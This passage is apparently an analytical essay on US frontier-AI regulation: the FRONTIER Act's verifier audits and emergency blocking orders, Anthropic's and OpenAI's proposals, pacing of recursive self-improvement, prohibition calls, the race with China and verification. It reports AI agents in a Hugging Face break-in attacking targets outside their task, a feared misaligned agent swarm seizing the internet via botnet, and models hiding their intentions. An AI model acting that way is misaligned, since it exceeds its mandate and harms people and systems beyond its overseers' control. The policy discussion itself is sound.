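The blueprint does not define key terms, including "severe risk", on which several of the duties depend. OpenAI wants CAISI to work out later, with the developers it would be measuring, how to measure progress towards self-improving AI. Khan thinks the government could hire the people and build the methods itself, and that government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are only about five frontier laboratories. CAISI lost its new director within days in 2026, which gives some reason to doubt this.

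The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of the problem. Each large developer would write its own framework, and the yearly audit would check whether the developer had followed it. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days, so a developer couldn't promise very little. The system's quality would depend on how demanding these requirements were, and the companies with the most expertise would have the most to say when the department asked for public comments.

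The bill has more safeguards for the verifiers' independence. Verifiers must show they are independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and can lose it if models they have verified turn out not to be safe enough. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent in practice. However, developers would still choose their verifier, and the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim can prove wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without that protection, but it would leave a merely careless verifier with little to fear except losing its licence.

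### Could officials abuse a power to block models?

A government power to block dangerous models could also be used against harmless ones. If a chief executive criticised the president and the government then found the company's next model dangerous on secret evidence, the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars while it contested the finding. Amodei wants the government to have a blocking power, but he also wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". His company has reason to want that protection, because in June 2026 the administration revoked public access to its Fable model without any published standard.

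The FRONTIER Act would put the power in the hands of the Secretary of Commerce, with these steps:

1. The Secretary decides provisionally that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and orders the developer to suspend or restrict it. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must show the evidence, justify the order and decide within 30 days of the request.
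3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most.
4. To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a fresh finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which can cancel it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, so it would apply to models like those involved in the July break-ins.

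These safeguards are serious but weakest at the start. The hearing takes place inside the Secretary's own department, and no court can review a provisional order unless the developer claims that the law is unconstitutional. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, as in the earlier example, a 45-day delay would cost the company about $570 million, so even a private threat to issue an order might make a company cooperate. The definition of "imminent" is also loose. It means a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so a risk could count as imminent even if the harm were years away.

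The bill's best protection is a clause that makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An informal ban on those grounds, with no written finding or time limit, would be unenforceable. But the clause applies only to that reason, so an official who claimed to be protecting trade secrets or controlling exports might be able to avoid it.

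Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a federal judge before halting a model, and would bar all other agencies from doing so. This would make political abuse much harder. The process needn't be slow, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but a judge with no technical staff would have to assess the evidence very quickly. If the evidence is unclear, a model stays in use under Anthropic's draft until a judge is convinced, so the draft is more likely than the FRONTIER Act to leave a dangerous model in use. The FRONTIER Act is more likely to halt a safe one, because a model can be out of use for 45 days before any judge looks at the case.

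OpenAI's proposal avoids abuse of the power to block a model's release by giving that power to nobody. If CAISI found that a model could help someone start an epidemic, the developer would have to publish the finding and its own response, and could then release the model. The proposal would rely on publicity and lawsuits to deter the developer, but lawsuits do little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway.

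An official can also abuse the power by not using it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary may do nothing. The emergency-order procedure requires him to tell Congress about the orders he issues, but not about the referrals he ignores. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on chip exports. That is only an allegation, but a Secretary with a financial interest in the industry would have a reason not to act against a dangerous model. Congress could require him to explain every refusal in writing, or let the verifier take its evidence to a judge.

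### After the midterm elections

The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry and resists anything that might slow the industry down. If he vetoed a bill, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

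The FRONTIER Act has gained supporters but made little progress in Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December. By September, eleven related bills had left the House science committee, but none had reached the floor. By mid-November the Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but no hearing appears to have taken place. If Congress doesn't pass the Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

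The next version will probably be different, because Trahan has been rewriting the bill to include floor preemption, wider incident reporting and new audits of AI systems that help to build other AI systems. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. Her version would please the coalition and the Democrats who disliked the June draft. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". But floor preemption would leave developers facing stricter rules in some states, so Republicans and the industry would have less reason to support the bill. It needs some Republican votes to pass the Senate.

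A deal might look like the Senate draft, with stronger federal powers in exchange for fewer state laws. In early December, AP found no agreement on preemption or on which ideas should go into a final bill. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic than a year earlier, partly because state laws are putting pressure on Congress to act.

States may well act before Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and Fiefia, who has since won a seat in Utah's senate, plans to bring his bill back in 2027. If more states pass laws like California's while Congress argues, developers will be more eager for a federal law, and Trahan will have more bargaining power.

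## Is oversight enough, or must development also slow down?

The FRONTIER Act would let an official stop a dangerous model, but it would not limit how quickly a developer could build the next one. Some supporters of oversight now think speed itself is the problem, because a developer may replace a model before anyone has finished checking it.

Suppose evaluators need 60 days to test a model properly. If its developer finishes a new model every 180 days, officials have test results for the newest model two-thirds of the time. That falls to a third of the time with a new model every 90 days. With one every 45 days, officials never have results for the newest model and can't honestly say whether it is safe. They could forbid developers to use any model until the tests were complete, but that would itself slow development.

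Developers may be speeding up because their models help to build the next models (recursive self-improvement). *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that in November METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR could report the speedup but had no power to make Anthropic slow down.

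### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a hundred times as many as signed the 2024 letter. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

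In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that the letter depends on three claims: developers are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and being able to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. Both work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally wants faster innovation. They find good evidence that models are taking over more and more research tasks, and cite a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99% of them by 2032. They are less sure how much this will speed up progress, because a shortage of computing power or diminishing returns to research could hold it back.

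*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, outlines a plan for pacing in which officials would set thresholds at which automated research is likely to become severely dangerous. A developer that crossed one would have incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would keep more of AI's benefits than a general halt. But Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, so for now they recommend only preparations that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

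### Why Amodei changed his mind

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models at the time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way. Amodei writes in his September essay that studying them to learn how to control powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

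He thinks current models are a much better subject because they do misbehave and researchers can find out why. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. The extra time is useful only if they spend it on safety work, as Gan's model also implies.

This became urgent for Amodei because of the speedup since the summer and the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He fears that within 6–12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no probability, but by September 2027 people will be able to judge whether AI had become as capable as he feared.

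His September plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, so that outsiders can verify whether it keeps its promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic could take the first step alone. The second is legally awkward because competitors who agree to release better products more slowly look much like a cartel. El Litoral's *Los colosos de la industria de la inteligencia piden artificialmente frenar* (2026) explains that they would need express permission from the federal government.

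The third step has four levels, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause. The middle two are compulsory tests of powerful models before release and an agreed speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

### Five principles for a law

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law to put some of this into effect. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, gives a useful summary of its five principles:

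1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block their training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer has embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and there would probably be exceptions for safety and security work.
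5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds with safety and security requirements attached, and blocks any model that is too capable for the protections it has.

The last principle goes well beyond the FRONTIER Act, because the agency could stop a model without claiming that a catastrophe was imminent. It also gives a great deal of work to CAISI, the government testing centre that Amodei suggests for the job.

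He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A hypothetical example shows why the comparison fits. Suppose the next generation of models takes 180 days to build, each generation halves the time needed to build the one after it, and nobody works on a new generation during the waiting period.

| Waiting period | Time to build five generations | Time to build ten generations |
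|---|---|---|
| None | 349 days | 360 days |
| 14 days | 405 days | 486 days |
| 60 days | 589 days | 900 days |
| 90 days | 709 days | 1,170 days |

Without a required wait between generations, the last five arrive within 11 days. With a 90-day wait, they take 461 days, which gives people some chance to examine each one. The rule therefore slows development substantially only if progress accelerates sharply.

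In practice the effect would be smaller, because developers could keep working with their older models. They might also take bigger steps between generations, or make many small improvements that never count as "significantly more capable". Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI says the proposed waiting periods are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

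Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for its own models. Reuters observed that this is much less than Amodei wants the law to require (cited in Parekh 2026, *AI*). A company that waited 90 days alone would risk losing its lead, so the gap is consistent with his argument that pacing needs rules for everyone. The gap also means nobody has yet tried the longer wait.

The other principles depend on tests and reports that can catch a developer acting in bad faith. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports these principles but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already has one document for complying with California's SB 53 and another setting out the policy it actually follows.

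### Prohibition

The Future of Life Institute published a much stronger demand in October 2025. More than 700 people called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* lists signatories as different as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

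The statement acknowledges AI's potential to improve health and prosperity, and its supporters can fairly claim that their proposal would preserve many of the benefits. The prohibition would apply to AI that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task, so programmers could keep today's models, hospitals could adopt them more widely, and drug companies could go on using specialised systems like the one that helped design rentosertib.

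However, Amodei's forecasts of very fast growth depend on AI that does most cognitive tasks far better than people, which is close to what the signatories want to prohibit. People who share those forecasts would expect a prohibition to lose, or at least postpone, most of AI's value, while people who expect more from specialised tools would expect a much smaller loss.

How much people would lose also depends on how long the prohibition lasts. If scientists could settle the question in five years, people would get the benefits five years late. But a ban that stays in place until there is a consensus might never end. The worried forecasters and the sceptics hardly moved towards agreement in two months of discussing AI's risks, and the statement doesn't specify how much agreement would be enough.

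A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes further. According to Common Dreams, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Unlike the 2025 statement, the bill has no provision for lifting the ban if scientists and the public change their minds. The pause could delay better models that fall far short of superintelligence.

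The best argument for such a ban is that regulators can't do what Amodei wants. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. An agency that approved models one at a time might give dangerous companies "a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to capability thresholds, but officials enforcing a ban would face a similar problem, since they would have to decide which training run might produce superintelligence. They could set a low limit on computing power to be safe, but a lower limit would also forbid more of the AI that is useful.

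### Can careful building make the risks very small?

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons in November: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. The last reason matters most, because building very powerful AI before China would do little good if nobody knew how to build it safely.

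But, as thezvi objects, Amodei only asserts that careful building can make the risks "very small". Methods that work on today's models might fail on models that are better at hiding their intentions, and Amodei wants another year or two of research even for today's models. By his own account, the risk isn't very small at the current pace of development. His claim is about what people could achieve if they made the right choices, and it can't yet be tested.

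thezvi also wants him to separate his objections. If the trouble with a pause is China, Amodei should welcome a pause that China verifiably joined. If he would reject even that one, he should say so, and his case would then rest on the benefits and on his belief that AI can be safe. Amodei's position isn't clear. He put a full pause at the top of his ladder of international agreements in September, but in November he called pausing undesirable without making an exception for a worldwide one.

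### The argument that China would take the lead

The day after the September essay appeared, President Trump refused to slow AI development, telling reporters in Ireland that America was ahead of China and should stay ahead. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) reports that he said a day later that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, and that Vice President JD Vance called the companies' appeals for regulation a Trojan horse.

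80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, who used to lead the administration's AI policy, putting the case more fully: the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". Amodei accepts much of this. He thinks a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, and that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. The two men disagree mainly about whether the United States can safely give up some of its lead.

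In the waiting-period example, three 90-day waits add up to a delay of about nine months. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, that would eliminate the whole lead.

But Chinese developers might not keep up their pace if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is the most detailed attempt to work out what would happen. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, measured by public release. The true gap is probably larger, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months. The Institute for Progress estimates that American developers' roughly 16-to-1 advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead through *distillation*, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. They also gain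 from published research and from waiting for training materials to get cheaper.

This changes what a slowdown would cost, and the cost depends on the kind of slowdown:

- **American developers delay their releases.** Chinese developers then have to wait longer for new models to copy. A six-month delay might leave the gap roughly where it is.
- **American developers use less computing power to improve capabilities.** If an advantage of 16 to 1 is worth 13 months, and each doubling counts equally, one doubling is worth a little over three months. Moving half their computing power into safety research would therefore cost American developers about three months of their lead, as long as their total computing power kept growing as before. Moving three-quarters would cost about six and a half months, which is nearly all of it.

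These estimates are rough, and the one for distillation relies on very little evidence. Some measures show a much smaller gap. Hot Air reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is weaker evidence than the dozens of tests behind the estimate of six or seven months, but it is a reason not to plan on using up the whole lead.

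Fist and Khan warn that delayed releases also have a drawback. If developers keep improving models that only their own staff can use, the United States would keep its lead over China, but the gap between what a few companies can do and what everyone else can do would grow.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a small lead in models would produce military domination. AI-driven drones require minerals, factories and trained people as well as models. A lead of a few months could be decisive in cyberattacks, where new software is immediately useful, but could matter far less where a country must first build thousands of aircraft.

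### Chip controls and Beijing's reaction

Amodei wants to widen the American lead over China so that developers can slow down without losing it. He favours tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling, theft of models and unauthorised distillation. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese developers back, and that they have stayed close partly by using loopholes in the export rules. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but the estimates from the Institute for Progress also support its argument.

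Distillation is harder to protect against. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, although the company expects attackers to find ways round them. Developers can hide a model's reasoning, but customers who use the model to write software still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and competitors can train on those.

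Beijing reacted badly to the September essay. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Hot Air. The complaint has some substance, because Amodei was asking China to discuss limits on AI while asking Washington to make sure that China stayed behind.

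A wider lead over the next three to five years could make negotiation harder, rather than easier as he expects. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the other country sprints to overtake it. Making the trailing country more afraid of a catastrophe eliminates that outcome in the model, but taking away its chips does not. If the model is right, evidence about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in may be worth sharing with Beijing even if it is embarrassing.

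China may already be receptive to some of it. Its official AI safety framework warns of a trend towards recursive self-improvement, although Chinese researchers have published a plan for achieving it. Amodei has welcomed the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a modest step that doesn't require either side to slow down.

### Could anyone verify an agreement?

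The New Indian Express questions whether compliance with Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI development could be verified. It cites the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests, which did not cover underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei compares his limit to the arms agreements of the 1970s, but those capped missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

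There is also no agreed unit for measuring the speed of AI development. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. An American agency could partly address this by sending evaluators into companies to read their records, but China and the United States are unlikely to admit each other's evaluators.

The lower levels of Amodei's ladder look more practical. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download one and test whether it helps with biological weapons. Such tests wouldn't reveal what a developer does with unpublished models, and users can remove the safeguards from published ones. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity more easily than they could read a rival's research. Fist and colleagues want governments to fund technology now that would let countries check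 each other's use of AI without trusting each other. The Toda Peace Institute wants the UN to start a process on verification before the next big advance, because it considers a coalition of democracies too narrow for global risks.

Verification matters less if the United States can slow down alone. ChinaTalk concludes that it probably can, within limits. An American law would then need only American inspectors, although a pause of several years would also need Chinese inspectors.

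### Who gains from slower competitors?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Others suspect that the call to slow down is a plan to keep out newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said that rules for developers who can afford armies of lawyers would let the established companies write the rules. A centre at Fudan University had raised a similar suspicion in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) in June, when Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement within days of reportedly filing to sell shares.

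Pacing could help or hurt the leader, depending on how Congress writes the rules. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, a company catching up could use its new models at once, while the leader would lose 60 to 90 days each time. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this would hurt the leader badly. Requiring expensive certificates for every large model would instead protect companies that already had them. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November essay, so investors apparently didn't expect the plan to cost the company much, or didn't expect Congress to adopt it.

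The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news and spam. The model now looks primitive. The example is a good reason to ask developers for evidence, but a weaker argument against caution, because OpenAI released the full model nine months later and the world lost very little by waiting.

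Anthropic's own lobbying is the most damaging evidence about its motives. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that the government should be able to block models before a danger becomes imminent. The draft bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress since October falls short on both points. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, calls the essay very good but doesn't believe Anthropic will fight for its proposals. He suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic has to take a public position on it.
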